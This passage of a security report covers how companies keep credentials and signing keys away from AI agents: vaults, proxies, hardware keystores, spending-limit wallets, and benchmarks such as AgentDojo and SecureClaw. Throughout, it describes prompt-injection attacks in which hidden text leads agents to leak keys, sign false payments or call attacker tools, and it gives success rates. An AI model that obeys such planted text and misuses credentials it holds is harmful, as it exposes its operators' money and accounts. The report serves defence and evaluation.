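| Leaving credentials in histories or temporary files | 5 | 5 |

Some skills appear in more than one row.

Keeping a key out of the prompt is not enough if a tool that the agent runs can print it. Programmers often print a value to check their code and forget to remove the line. On an ordinary computer, few people would see the output, but agent frameworks capture what a skill prints and add it to the model's context, where an attacker can try to get the model to repeat it. One skill for Google Workspace printed its tokens this way.

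About 72% of the skills with credentials written into them had a project history that mentioned an AI coding assistant. Chen and colleagues suggest that such assistants spread insecure habits, but they give no comparable figure for skills without leaks, so the 72% may just reflect how many skills people now write with AI.

After Chen and colleagues reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the skills with hardcoded credentials. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a project. Deleting a key from the original does not remove it from the forks, so the owner has to revoke the key.

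The 3.1% may be an underestimate, because the code analysis did not track credentials passed from one variable to another. The figure also comes from a single marketplace, so it may not hold for others.

### Where the key is at the moment of use

The main ways of keeping a key differ in where its readable form exists when a program uses it:

| Custody | Where the key is during use | What an attacker who controls the agent can do |
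|---|---|---|
| Plain storage | In the agent's context, memory or files | Copy the key and use it anywhere |
| Vault that hands the key over | In the memory of the program that requested it | Copy the key if the agent can reach that memory |
| Proxy outside the agent's environment | In the proxy's memory, then in the request to the service | Send requests through the proxy |
| Hardware that never exports the key | Inside the device | Request operations from the device |

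A vault is a program that stores keys and releases them to approved programs. It keeps keys out of code and configuration files and lets the company manage them in one place. Sambrook and Sovio point out in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) that the key still enters the memory of the server that uses it, and anyone who can copy that memory can recover the key. If the agent itself requests the key from the vault, it receives the same bearer token it would have found in a file.

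Isolating tools from the agent helps protect credentials. In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe their company's platform, which runs the agent and its tools in separate containers, each with its own files and processes. A secret enters only the container that needs it, normally the tool's. The agent cannot look inside that container, but a poorly written tool could still include the secret in a result it returns to the agent.

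With a proxy, the key doesn't have to enter the tool's environment either. The agent or its tool sends a request without the key, and the proxy adds it before forwarding the request. The software company Deno sells a sandbox for running AI-generated code in which the code gets only a placeholder, which is replaced with the real key when a request leaves for an approved host. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced a similar feature in April, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a proxy that holds the tokens its coding agents need to reach their models.

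The list of approved hosts is essential, because a proxy that added the key to every request would also send it to an attacker's server. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare company's proxy that limits the destination, size and rate of requests. An audit had found the company's credentials scattered across startup scripts and configuration files, some of which any user of the machine could read. According to the paper, an attacker who takes over an agent now gains access to the proxy but not to the keys. The attacker can misuse the proxy while the agent is running but cannot copy a key and use it later from another computer.

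A proxy or vault also gathers many keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite the AI platform Hugging Face, which in June 2024 disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications. The company advised customers to replace their credentials.

Hardware offers the strongest protection for keys. A hardware security module is a device built to hold them, and many computers contain a smaller chip for the same purpose, called a trusted platform module (TPM). Either can generate a private key internally and sign data with it, so that programs receive only the signature. Sambrook and Sovio tested whether hostile text could make an agent read out a private key. When the key was in an ordinary file, the attack succeeded in 22.2% of 36 trials across three models. When the agent had to use a TPM keystore instead, the attack never succeeded, because there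 was no key file to read. They ran most of their tests on a software imitation of the hardware and confirmed that the same code worked with a real TPM. Keeping the key secret does not prevent an agent from using the device to sign something harmful.

### Making a stolen token useless

Keeping keys in hardware does not directly help with a service that expects a bearer token, because some program has to send the token itself. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, covers OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to online accounts. It recommends sender-constrained tokens, which work only if the sender also proves that it has a particular secret. In one version, called DPoP, the sender proves this with a private key that never leaves its own system, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

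In Ganesan's design for agents, a program separate from the agent holds a different private key for each service, in secure hardware where available. The program signs a statement describing the agent's proposed action, and the service returns a short-lived token tied to that key. For risky actions, a person must also approve the exact action with a passkey, a credential used in place of a password.

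Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation. The design depends on the software that launches the agent to report correctly which service it is connected to, which is a stronger assumption than in designs that treat the whole runtime as untrusted. If a service accepts only ordinary tokens, a broker has to hold them, and the company then gets much the same protection as it would from a proxy.

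### Expiry, scope, rotation and revocation

A company can also limit the damage from a leaked token by making it expire quickly. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, recommend that bearer tokens expire within an hour. A thief who steals a one-hour token 20 minutes after it is issued has 40 minutes to use it, which is still plenty of time for software to copy a mailbox.

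Short-lived access tokens often come with a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that a program exchanges for new ones. Expiry helps only if the refresh token is kept somewhere safer. The Google Workspace skill in Chen and colleagues' study printed both tokens, so giving the access token a short lifetime would have achieved little. Lodderstedt and colleagues say that refresh tokens issued to programs that cannot keep a secret of their own must be sender-constrained or replaced after each use.

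A token's scope limits what it can do while it is valid. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend restricting each token to one service where possible, and to particular actions on that service. A token that can only send email would not let a thief read the company's mailbox. The service has to check these restrictions on every request. A narrow scope also limits what a misled agent can do through a proxy, which hiding the token does not.

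Rotation replaces a key with a new one. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, recommends a period in which both keys work, to avoid interruptions. *Nexus* (2026) tested rotation without such a period in six runs on a simulated Android phone. The server replaced the phone's token while a task was waiting. It rejected the old token every time, and no task finished until the experimenters paired the phone with the server again. With an unchanged token, all six tasks finished normally. An overlap would have avoided the delay. But it also gives anyone who has stolen the old token more time to use it, so it makes sense for routine replacement but not after a leak.

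Revocation cancels a key before it expires. *OpenPort Protocol* requires revocation to take effect everywhere immediately and recommends an emergency switch that cuts off all agent access. Companies usually revoke an employee's credentials when the employee leaves. For an agent, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists many more occasions, such as the end of a task, a change of model or prompt, a poisoned memory, or a detected injection. It recommends giving the agent a lasting identity for record-keeping and attaching short-lived, narrow permissions to that identity.

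Revoking a token does not necessarily stop everything a program started with it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that the program may already have used the token to create another one or to start a job that never checks the original again. If an agent schedules an email for tomorrow and the service checks the token only when scheduling the email, revoking the token tonight will not stop the email. Short expiry times leave the same gap unless the service checks the token again before acting.

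Many owners do not revoke leaked keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of leaked credentials that the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026.

### CapSeal, step by step

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a broker that uses credentials on an agent's behalf. CapSeal dates from April 2026 and goes further than a simple proxy, because it restricts the form of each request as well as its destination. A web request goes through six steps:

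1. **Session.** The agent connects to the broker through a channel on the same computer. The broker gets the identity of the calling process from the operating system, so the process cannot pretend to be another one.
2. **Request for a capability.** The agent gives the name of a credential, but not its value, and states what it wants to do. The statement includes the host, the path on that host, the type of request and the format of its contents.
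3. **Policy check.** The broker grants the capability, refuses it or requires further approval. If it grants the capability, it returns a handle that works only in this session and over this channel.
4. **Invocation.** The agent sends the handle and the contents of the request, together with a sequence number, a single-use random value and the time, which prevent replay.
5. **Execution.** The broker checks that the handle is still valid and has uses left, and that the request has the permitted destination, size and format. It then adds the credential, sends the request itself, and removes any credentials from the response before returning it.
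6. **Audit record.** The broker adds its decision to a log whose entries form a cryptographic chain, so later tampering is detectable.

To have the agent email the invoice, a company could allow it a single request to the email service's sending function, limited to one recipient and one attachment. The agent could not use that capability to read the mailbox, even if the company's token permits reading it.

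CapSeal also covers SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote computers. Many developers let a program use their SSH key through a forwarding connection, which keeps the key secret but lets the program log in wherever the key works. CapSeal's broker instead runs the remote command itself. It accepts only commands that match an approved pattern, and it checks the remote computer's own key to confirm it has reached the right machine.

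Jin, Guo and Cheung compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent the credential directly. They used scripted tasks with fixed prompts, including prompts that asked the agent to reveal the credential or to use it somewhere it should not. The two baselines had identical results:

| Result | Web requests, baselines | Web requests, CapSeal | SSH, baselines | SSH, CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
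| Credential leaked | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised use succeeded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate task completed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For web requests, CapSeal prevented leaks that happened in every baseline trial. This is expected because only the baseline agents had a credential to reveal, but it confirms that the broker did not expose the credential some other way in these tests. The SSH tests don't provide this evidence because nothing leaked from the baselines either.

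The tests also don't show whether CapSeal prevents unauthorised use, because no attempt succeeded against the baselines. This gap matters because restricting how an agent uses a credential is CapSeal's main advantage over a proxy that only hides it. A useful test would need attacks that work when the agent has the credential.

CapSeal added little delay. The median web request took 0.309 milliseconds with it and 0.160 milliseconds without it, and the overhead for SSH was 0.208 milliseconds. The measurements used local servers and did not include a language model, which would normally take far longer to produce a reply than the broker takes to check that reply.

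CapSeal's trusted computing base includes the broker, its policy engine, the secret store and the log. The operating system must keep the agent's process separate from them. An attacker with full administrator rights on the computer could read the credentials from the broker's memory. Jin, Guo and Cheung suggest running the broker in a trusted execution environment, but the prototype they tested did not.

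### Corvic's test of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues all work for Corvic, which sells a vault for agents. Corvic's product gives the agent the name of a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and software outside the sandbox adds the credential to requests for that connector's host. The product is therefore a proxy as well as a vault, as this report uses those terms.

On September 27, 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran 16 probes from inside the sandbox, after deciding what result each should give. As a positive control, they sent GitHub a request that works only with a valid credential. The request succeeded, even though the code that sent it contained no credential. This result matters because a sandbox with no working network connection would also leak nothing.

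The negative controls sent requests to websites that return a copy of each request, and none of the copies contained the credential. A request to OpenAI failed for lack of authentication, so the vault had not attached the GitHub credential there either. Searches of 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations found no credentials. Attempts to obtain credentials from the cloud provider's internal service timed out. All 16 probes gave the expected result.

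A connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics, did not work because the vault was set to put the key in a request header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues counted this as a functional failure, not a security failure, because nothing leaked. The failure left the FRED experiment without a working positive control, so the GitHub experiment provides most of the evidence. FRED's requirement also conflicts with the advice of Jones and Hardt, who recommend against putting tokens in web addresses because browsers and servers often record those addresses.

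This is a vendor's small study of its own product. Kenney and colleagues describe it as a functional check, not a certification. They did not test what happens if an approved host redirects a request elsewhere or if an attacker takes over the host. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts its keys, whether it separates customers properly or whether its logs are complete.

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings are their own judgments, not measurements. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. If a GitHub token can delete a project, an agent can still ask the vault to use the token to delete it. Kenney and colleagues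 therefore recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and a check outside the model on what each request would do.

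## How a key that never leaks can still be misused

An agent may be able to misuse a key even if it cannot copy it. Suppose a company keeps its signing key in a hardware device and lets its agent send documents to the device for signing. Hidden text in an invoice can lead the agent to request a signature on a false payment order. The device signs the order and the bank accepts it, although the key never left the hardware. Brokers and vaults have the same weakness when they add a credential to any permitted request the agent sends. Besides keeping the key secret, the company therefore needs a separate control on what the key may sign.

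### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it let the compiler write to the directory that held the statistics file. That directory also held the billing file. A customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

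The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid. The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to its own directory, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to want it there. It could refuse to write to that one file, but the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare kept adding conditions to its rules for opening a file until they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

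Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, Tymshare and the customer. The compiler's requests to write a file did not specify which authority it was using. In his solution, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

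An agent that can request signatures creates much the same situation:

| Hardy's compiler | An agent with a signing service |
|---|---|
| The compiler may write to its directory | The service may sign with the company's key |
| Tymshare needs this for its statistics | The company needs this for genuine payments |
| A customer names the billing file | A supplier's hidden text leads the agent to submit a false order |
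| The compiler's permission is valid | The agent's session is valid |
| Tymshare loses its billing records | The false order carries the company's signature |

The agent is harder to repair than the compiler. Each of the compiler's writes came from a known place in its code, where a programmer could attach the right capability. A language model receives the clerk's request and the supplier's text in the same context. David C called language models "inherently confusable" for this reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but probably not a language model, so the advice is to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model.

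The article also relays the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier cannot sign the company's payments, so an agent that has read the supplier's invoice could not request a signature either. This would be safe, but the agent could not finish the job without another source of authority.

### Valid commands in an unexpected order

Banks ran into a related problem with hardware security modules. To check the PINs that customers type into cash machines, a bank needs secret keys, and anyone with those keys could work out the PINs. Banks therefore keep the keys in these modules, which carry out a fixed set of commands without releasing the keys. The policy behind one widely used module was that no single bank employee should ever learn a customer's PIN.

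*API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) showed that valid commands sent in an unexpected order could break a security module's policy. Each command had a legitimate purpose, and the module carried it out correctly. But the designers had not foreseen every way of combining the commands, and some combinations revealed PINs. An attacker only had to be able to send the module commands, as some of the bank's programmers could, and did not have to open it.

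Anderson, Bond and colleagues (2005) report in *Cryptographic processors* that two of these flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. New features made the problem worse. The module's original designer maintained that it was secure when he sold it and that commands added later had made it insecure. In another case, a bank commissioned a command for a one-time conversion of its records. The designers warned that the command was dangerous and said the bank should remove it afterwards. Nobody did, and about a year later a programmer noticed that it could expose PINs.

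Certification did not help much, because it covered the hardware and not the commands. IBM's 4758 module earned the highest United States rating for tamper resistance, but the software that almost all its customers received had serious flaws of this kind.

Anderson and colleagues describe a design dilemma. If a module performs any operation its host computer requests, an attacker who takes over the host can use the keys at will, even though they "remain in our custody". If the module instead enforces detailed rules for one application, it has to use a secret safely while answering requests that an attacker may have chosen. In 2005, nobody knew a general method for designing such a module, though researchers had some success with programs that search for harmful sequences of commands.

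The same dilemma applies to a signing device for an agent, because an agent can try many more combinations than a clerk. A small set of commands leaves fewer combinations to check. Limiting how much the device will do also helps. Bond and Anderson describe machines for selling prepaid electricity, each with a module that counted its sales. After selling a set amount, the machine stopped until the distributor authorised more, which limited the loss if someone stole the machine.

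### Committing to a document before the agent starts

Sambrook and Sovio treat a hardware keystore, the device or chip that holds a signing key, as a potential confused deputy. Any request that arrives through a valid session gets a signature, whether it reflects the operator's wishes or a hidden instruction. Their design has five layers:

1. Only registered agents can reach the keystore, and the operator sets the most that each one may do.
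2. Each conversation gets a short-lived session, which records the user's exact request before the agent reads anything else.
3. Fixed rules check which tools the agent may use, how many signatures it has requested and, where possible, which document it wants to sign. They also flag any session in which the agent has fetched a web page.
4. A language model judges whether the request fits what the user asked for. If it is unsure, if the session has a flag, or if nobody specified the document in advance, a person has to decide.
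5. The keystore signs the document and returns only the signature.

The strength of the protection depends on how much the operator can specify in advance. Sambrook and Sovio illustrate this with two versions of a programming task.

In one version, the operator has already reviewed a correction to some code, and the agent only has to apply it and have it signed. Before the agent starts, trusted software records a hash of the approved document d. When the agent later requests a signature on a document m, the request can proceed only if

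SHA-256(m) = SHA-256(d).

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, so any change to the document changes its hash, and the system then refuses to sign. The agent cannot replace the recorded hash because its tools do not include the command for setting that hash.

In the other version, the operator asks the agent to find the bug and fix it. The fix doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing to hash. A person has to approve the signature, and if nobody responds, the system counts that as a refusal.

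SecureClaw also ties each approval to one exact request, but the agent proposes that request after reading the invoice. Here the operator finalizes the document before the agent reads anything that could mislead it.

Sambrook and Sovio tested the version with a known document on three models, using hidden instructions in the material that the agents read. The overall attack success rate fell from 18.1% to zero:

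| Attacker's goal | Trials | Success without the checks | Success with all five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document | 72 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Sign another document before the real task | 36 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Read out the private key | 36 | 22.2% | 0% |
| All goals | 144 | 18.1% | 0% |

In the signing trials, the keystore held the key even when the other layers were off. The attacks still succeeded in 18 of 108 trials, which is direct evidence that keeping a key secret does not prevent its misuse.

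The drop to zero follows mostly from the design, since a substituted document cannot match the recorded hash. The 18.1% is less informative about agents in general because Sambrook and Sovio told the models to follow every instruction they came across and left out a fourth model that resisted almost all the attacks. Every legitimate task the models attempted succeeded both with and without the checks.

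A separate test covered tasks with no document known in advance. False tool descriptions led two models to get the wrong document signed in 86.7% and 100% of trials, with 30 trials per model. None of these attacks succeeded when the system required a person's approval, but no person took part and the requests timed out. The test therefore shows that the system signs nothing without approval, but not that a reviewer would notice a bad request. The language-model judge was unreliable against plausible requests, so the guarantee depends on the commitment or the person.

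A company could get similar protection by keeping the key in hardware and asking a person to approve every signature. With a commitment, nobody has to approve the same document twice, which avoids approval fatigue.

The agent also needs its own key. Ordinary programming tools can sign through the same hardware without passing any of the other checks, so an agent that could run those tools with the same key would bypass those checks. Sambrook and Sovio recommend separate keys for people and agents.

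Without the language model, a signature took about 10 milliseconds with a TPM simulated in software and 350 milliseconds with a real one. When 20 agents shared a real TPM, 67 of 100 requests failed because the sessions ran out while the agents waited. These failures were safe, but they would be a nuisance in a busy office.

### Spending limits in an agent's wallet

A clerk may know which supplier to pay but not the amount, which is in the invoice. Without the amount, there is no complete payment to hash, but the company can still limit what the agent may pay.

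Much of the recent work on such limits concerns agents that pay in digital currencies. A wallet holds the key that signs payments, and a blockchain is the shared ledger that records them. Alqithami (2026) explains in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that nobody can reverse a finalised payment and that whoever can sign controls the money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore recommends enforcing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible.

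Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes a wallet system that makes eight checks before signing. They cover:

- the size of the payment, the agent's running totals, and the balance that would remain;
- the recipient's address, the blockchain and the type of operation;
- the time of day;
- whether the agent has paid under this policy before.

If a payment does not satisfy any of the owner's policies, the owner has to approve it.

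The wallet applies these checks to the payment itself, not to the agent's description of it. Otherwise, an agent could declare a $20 payment to an approved supplier while submitting a much larger payment to a stranger. The wallet reads the recipient, amount and currency from the data it is about to sign. It refuses to sign a bare hash, which would reveal none of these, and sends anything else it cannot read to the owner. Checking the payment itself also helps with honest mistakes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, notes that an agent may reason correctly about a trade and still produce the wrong transaction, for example by converting units incorrectly.

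An agent can exceed its daily budget if the wallet handles simultaneous requests incorrectly. Suppose $100 remains in the day's budget and the agent makes two requests for $80. If the wallet checked both before recording either, both would pass. Wang's system prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the money in one step. It counts the money as spent once it releases a signature, because the agent could keep the signed payment and send it later. An owner who freezes the agent therefore stops new signatures, but the agent could still send payments that were already signed.

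A misled agent could still do harm within its limits, for example by spending the whole day's budget in seconds. If the owner has issued several policies, a payment needs to satisfy only one, so the loosest policy determines which payments are allowed. The guarantee also holds only if the agent has no other way to reach the signing software. Wang has published the software and a plan for testing it against attacks, but no results.

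### Signatures that allow more than the buyer approved

Even if a wallet reads every field correctly, the signature may allow more than the fields suggest. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who lets an agent buy a coffee subscription for at most $25 by Friday. The wallet signs a permission that names the right shop, amount and deadline. But in one common format, the deadline limits only when somebody can submit the permission, not when the money can move. The shop can also send the money to any address. Someone who steals the shop's key a month later could therefore take the $25.

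To define what a wallet should check, You and colleagues compare two sets. Auth(σ) contains every sequence of payments that anyone holding the signed object σ could cause. ⟦M⟧ contains every sequence that the buyer's instructions M allow. The wallet should sign only if

Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦M⟧,

meaning that the signature makes nothing possible that the buyer did not allow.

Their program, Closure, checks this using the rules of the software that will process the payment. It works out the possible recipients R, the largest total amount A, and the earliest and latest times, f and l, at which money could move. If the buyer allows payees Y, a total of κ and the period from t₀ to t₁, Closure requires

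R ⊆ Y, A ≤ κ, and [f, l] ⊆ [t₀, t₁].

The currency and blockchain must also match. The coffee permission is within the amount limit, but it allows any recipient and sets no latest time, so Closure rejects it.

You and colleagues generated 2,130 signed objects and ran nearly 63,000 test programs to find out what each one allowed. Of these objects, 1,680 allowed a payment outside the buyer's instructions. Common checks accepted many of them:

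| Check before signing | Unauthorised objects accepted, out of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Simulate the intended payment | 840 |
| Compare addresses with an approved list, and check the amount and currency | 646 |
| Compare the displayed fields with the instructions | 570 |
| Compare the displayed fields and the expiry date | 295 |
| Closure | 0 |

Combining the address list with the comparison of fields and expiry did not solve the problem, since 265 objects passed both checks. Some had the same flaw as the coffee permission, and others would authorise the same payment twice if the agent retried it. Closure also accepted all 450 legitimate objects.

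You et al. wrote both Closure and the test programs, so the tests could miss the same violations as Closure. To reduce this risk, the team also used an automated tester that generated its own sequences of operations. In a sample, the tester found violations in 49 of 56 unauthorised objects and in none that Closure had accepted. Closure's guarantee depends on a list of payment software whose behaviour someone has verified. Closure rejects payments that use any other software, but it would still accept an unwanted purchase from the right shop.

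### Dividing a key among several signers

A company can split a signing key so that one stolen share is useless, just as custodians can split the key to an encrypted AI. A threshold signature lets a minimum number of the holders, such as two out of three, sign a document without ever putting the key back together. In Schnorr signatures, a common type, the main part of the signature is

s = r + e·x,

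where x is the private key, r is a fresh random number, and e is a number that depends on the document. In a simple version with two participants, each holds part of both secrets, so that x = x₁ + x₂ and r = r₁ + r₂. Then

s = (r₁ + e·x₁) + (r₂ + e·x₂).

Each participant computes one bracket, and the sum is an ordinary signature. Real schemes add protection against participants who cheat.

The document affects this calculation only through e, and the formula doesn't depend on whether the payment is a good idea. If both computers automatically sign whatever the agent sends, a misled agent gets its signature as easily as it would from one computer holding the whole key. Dividing the key limits misuse only if at least one participant checks the request and can refuse it, such as a policy engine that withholds its part of the signature.

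*ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026) warns that holding shares of a key is not the same as having authority to approve payments. A company may require two officers to approve a transfer but give the key shares to other people or machines that have no authority to approve it. An authorised transfer then needs both the officers' approval and enough shares.

Adding participants also does not guarantee more protection. Bond and Anderson studied a bank module in which several people each entered part of a key. Two of them could collude to load a key of their choice, although the procedure appeared to require all of them.

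Several signers can also fall for the same deception. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that attackers stole $1.46 billion in digital currency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Bybit's wallet required several people to sign, each with a separate key, and at least three did, according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The attackers had altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signers had hardware wallets but did not check the full transaction details on them.

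The attackers did not need to steal the signers' keys. No AI agent was involved, but an agent could similarly deceive a person who approves its payments if it writes the description shown on the screen. The description should therefore come from trusted software that reads the actual payment.

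## How containment is tested

All of these designs depend on trusted software refusing bad requests, and researchers test this in two ways. Most tests give an ordinary language model a normal job and put hostile text in some of what it reads. For example, a tester might hide an instruction in an invoice and see where the agent sends the invoice. The result depends on the model as well as the mediator, because if the model ignores the instruction, there is no bad request for the mediator to refuse.

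Other tests assume that the runtime is fully hostile. The tester leaves out the language model and sends the mediator forged requests, such as an approved email with a changed recipient. They show whether the boundary holds, but not how often a real agent would run into it.

### What the benchmarks contain

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated office, chat, travel and banking software. They wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and paired every task with every goal in the same environment:

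40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 attacks.

In one banking test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker tries to make it send as much money as possible to another account. The attacker's instructions appear where an outsider could have put them, such as in a file or an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

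*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers ten kinds of agent with 50 ordinary tasks, 20 ordinary tools and 400 attack tools. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool, and a task counts as complete if the agent uses every tool the task requires. A mediator that allowed only the 20 ordinary tools would therefore achieve an attack success rate of zero without recognising any attacks.

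A weak model can also look safe if only attack success is measured. Against the undefended model Mixtral-8x7B, 19% of attacks succeeded, compared with 56% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Mixtral completed none of the ordinary tasks and Claude completed all of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the share of tasks completed without an attack by the share of attacks that fail. Mixtral scores 0% on this measure and Claude 43.6%.

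*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tests for leaked data instead of harmful actions. Its 1,000 scenarios come from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario lists the private fields the agent can see (typically 29) and those the task needs (typically three). The benchmark defines seven channels through which the fields the task doesn't need could leak, including the final answer, messages between agents and shared memory.

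AgentLeak looks for leaks by searching for planted marker strings and recognisable formats, then using a language model to find paraphrases. Paraphrases made up 82% of the leaks it found, so ordinary code would have missed most of them. In a validation test, the language model missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages.

Across all of AgentLeak's runs with five models, some of them with defences, the final answer leaked private data in 27.2% of runs and messages between agents leaked it in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, only an internal channel leaked data, so checking just the final answer would have missed the leak. AgentLeak counts a message as a leak even if no outsider reads it, so its leak rates measure unnecessary exposure rather than harm.

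### SecureClaw against hostile text

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw, which combines reference IDs with approvals tied to exact requests, on all three benchmarks. They compared it with an undefended agent and three published defences. IPIGuard and DRIFT work inside the runtime, while Faramesh checks each action before it runs. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | AgentDojo, attacks succeeded | AgentDojo, tasks completed without attack | AgentLeak, attacked runs with a leak | Agent Security Bench, attacks succeeded | Agent Security Bench, tasks completed under attack |
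|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.48 | 70.10 | 93.95 | 91.65 | 0.85 |
| IPIGuard | 15.26 | 64.95 | 78.63 | 99.60 | 22.05 |
| DRIFT | 2.38 | 59.79 | 72.18 | 87.75 | 0.45 |
| Faramesh | 22.89 | 60.82 | 93.95 | 0.00 | 3.70 |
| SecureClaw | 0.64 | 60.82 | 3.23 | 0.00 | 88.90 |

With SecureClaw, 4 of 629 attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and none of 2,000 on Agent Security Bench, while 16 of 496 attacked AgentLeak runs leaked. No other defence in the comparison did well on both actions and leaks. The agent completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with SecureClaw, compared with 68 without it. Under attack, it completed 56.6% of its tasks with SecureClaw and 47.2% undefended. Checking a request against the policy took about 15 milliseconds, far less than a typical reply from a language model.

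The comparison has some weaknesses. Ma and Schmid supplied the policies that Faramesh enforced, so a team that knew Faramesh better might have got better results with it. Their tests on Agent Security Bench used only attacks that alter the user's own request, not attacks hidden in documents. Results also vary between runs, so small differences between defences are not very meaningful. When Ma and Schmid later repeated the AgentDojo test with the same settings, one attack succeeded instead of four, and the agent completed 55 ordinary tasks instead of 59.

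The agent's measured usefulness depends partly on how the test handles reference IDs. Trusted software replaced them with the real values before the benchmark checked the agent's work. Without this step, the agent completed 45 ordinary tasks instead of 55 in the repeat run. The replacement is reasonable because a working system would do the same before sending an email.

The four successful AgentDojo attacks all used actions that the policy permitted. Of the 16 AgentLeak failures, 15 were in the final answer, one was in a message between agents, and none were in shared memory. The test software automatically confirmed the release of final answers whenever the policy allowed it, like a user who always clicks "yes". A careful user might have caught some of those 15 leaks, but this wasn't tested because every run used automatic confirmation.

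### Switching off one control at a time

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Ma and Schmid did this on 24 attacked AgentLeak scenarios, switching off the reference IDs, the executor's checks, or both:

| Controls in use | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Reference IDs only | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
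| Executor's checks only | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Neither | 6 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

Messages leaked in none of the 48 runs with reference IDs and in 11 of the 48 without them. The executor's checks made no clear difference, as expected from the design. The sample is too small to estimate leak rates precisely. The last row also cannot be compared with the undefended agent in the main test, whose messages leaked in 92.7% of runs, because the ablation used a different selection of scenarios.

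The evidence for the executor comes from a separate test with one legitimate payment and four unauthorised ones. In the unauthorised cases, the runtime raised the amount from $100 to $10,000, changed the recipient, forged an approval or reused an old one. The executor blocked all four and allowed the legitimate payment. With its checks switched off, it allowed all five.

### Against a hostile runtime

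Ma and Schmid also sent 29 prepared requests, 25 of them hostile, directly to SecureClaw's mediators. Some of the hostile requests changed the recipient or text after approval, some used an approval from another session, and others used approvals that had expired or carried a future date. SecureClaw refused all 25 and accepted the four legitimate requests. The test needed those four to distinguish a working executor from a broken one that refuses everything.

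The executor's checks do not involve a language model, so the results of this test should carry over to any model. The benchmark results may not, because the main runs used a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, and a more capable model might complete more tasks or find more harmful actions that the policy permits.

Ma and Schmid repeated the full Agent Security Bench test with four other models:

| Model | Attacks succeeded without a defence | Attacks succeeded with SecureClaw | Tasks completed with SecureClaw |
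|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 0 of 2,000 | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.6% | 0 of 2,000 | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not reported | 0 of 2,000 | 94.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4% | 0 of 2,000 | 84.5% |

Researchers have tested leakage much less on other models. In a check of 50 AgentLeak scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4, nothing leaked through the final answer, messages or memory.

### How to read a zero

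Zero successes in 2,000 attacks does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 2,000 fail is (1 − p)^2000. The usual 95% confidence interval extends up to the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

(1 − p)^2000 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.0018.

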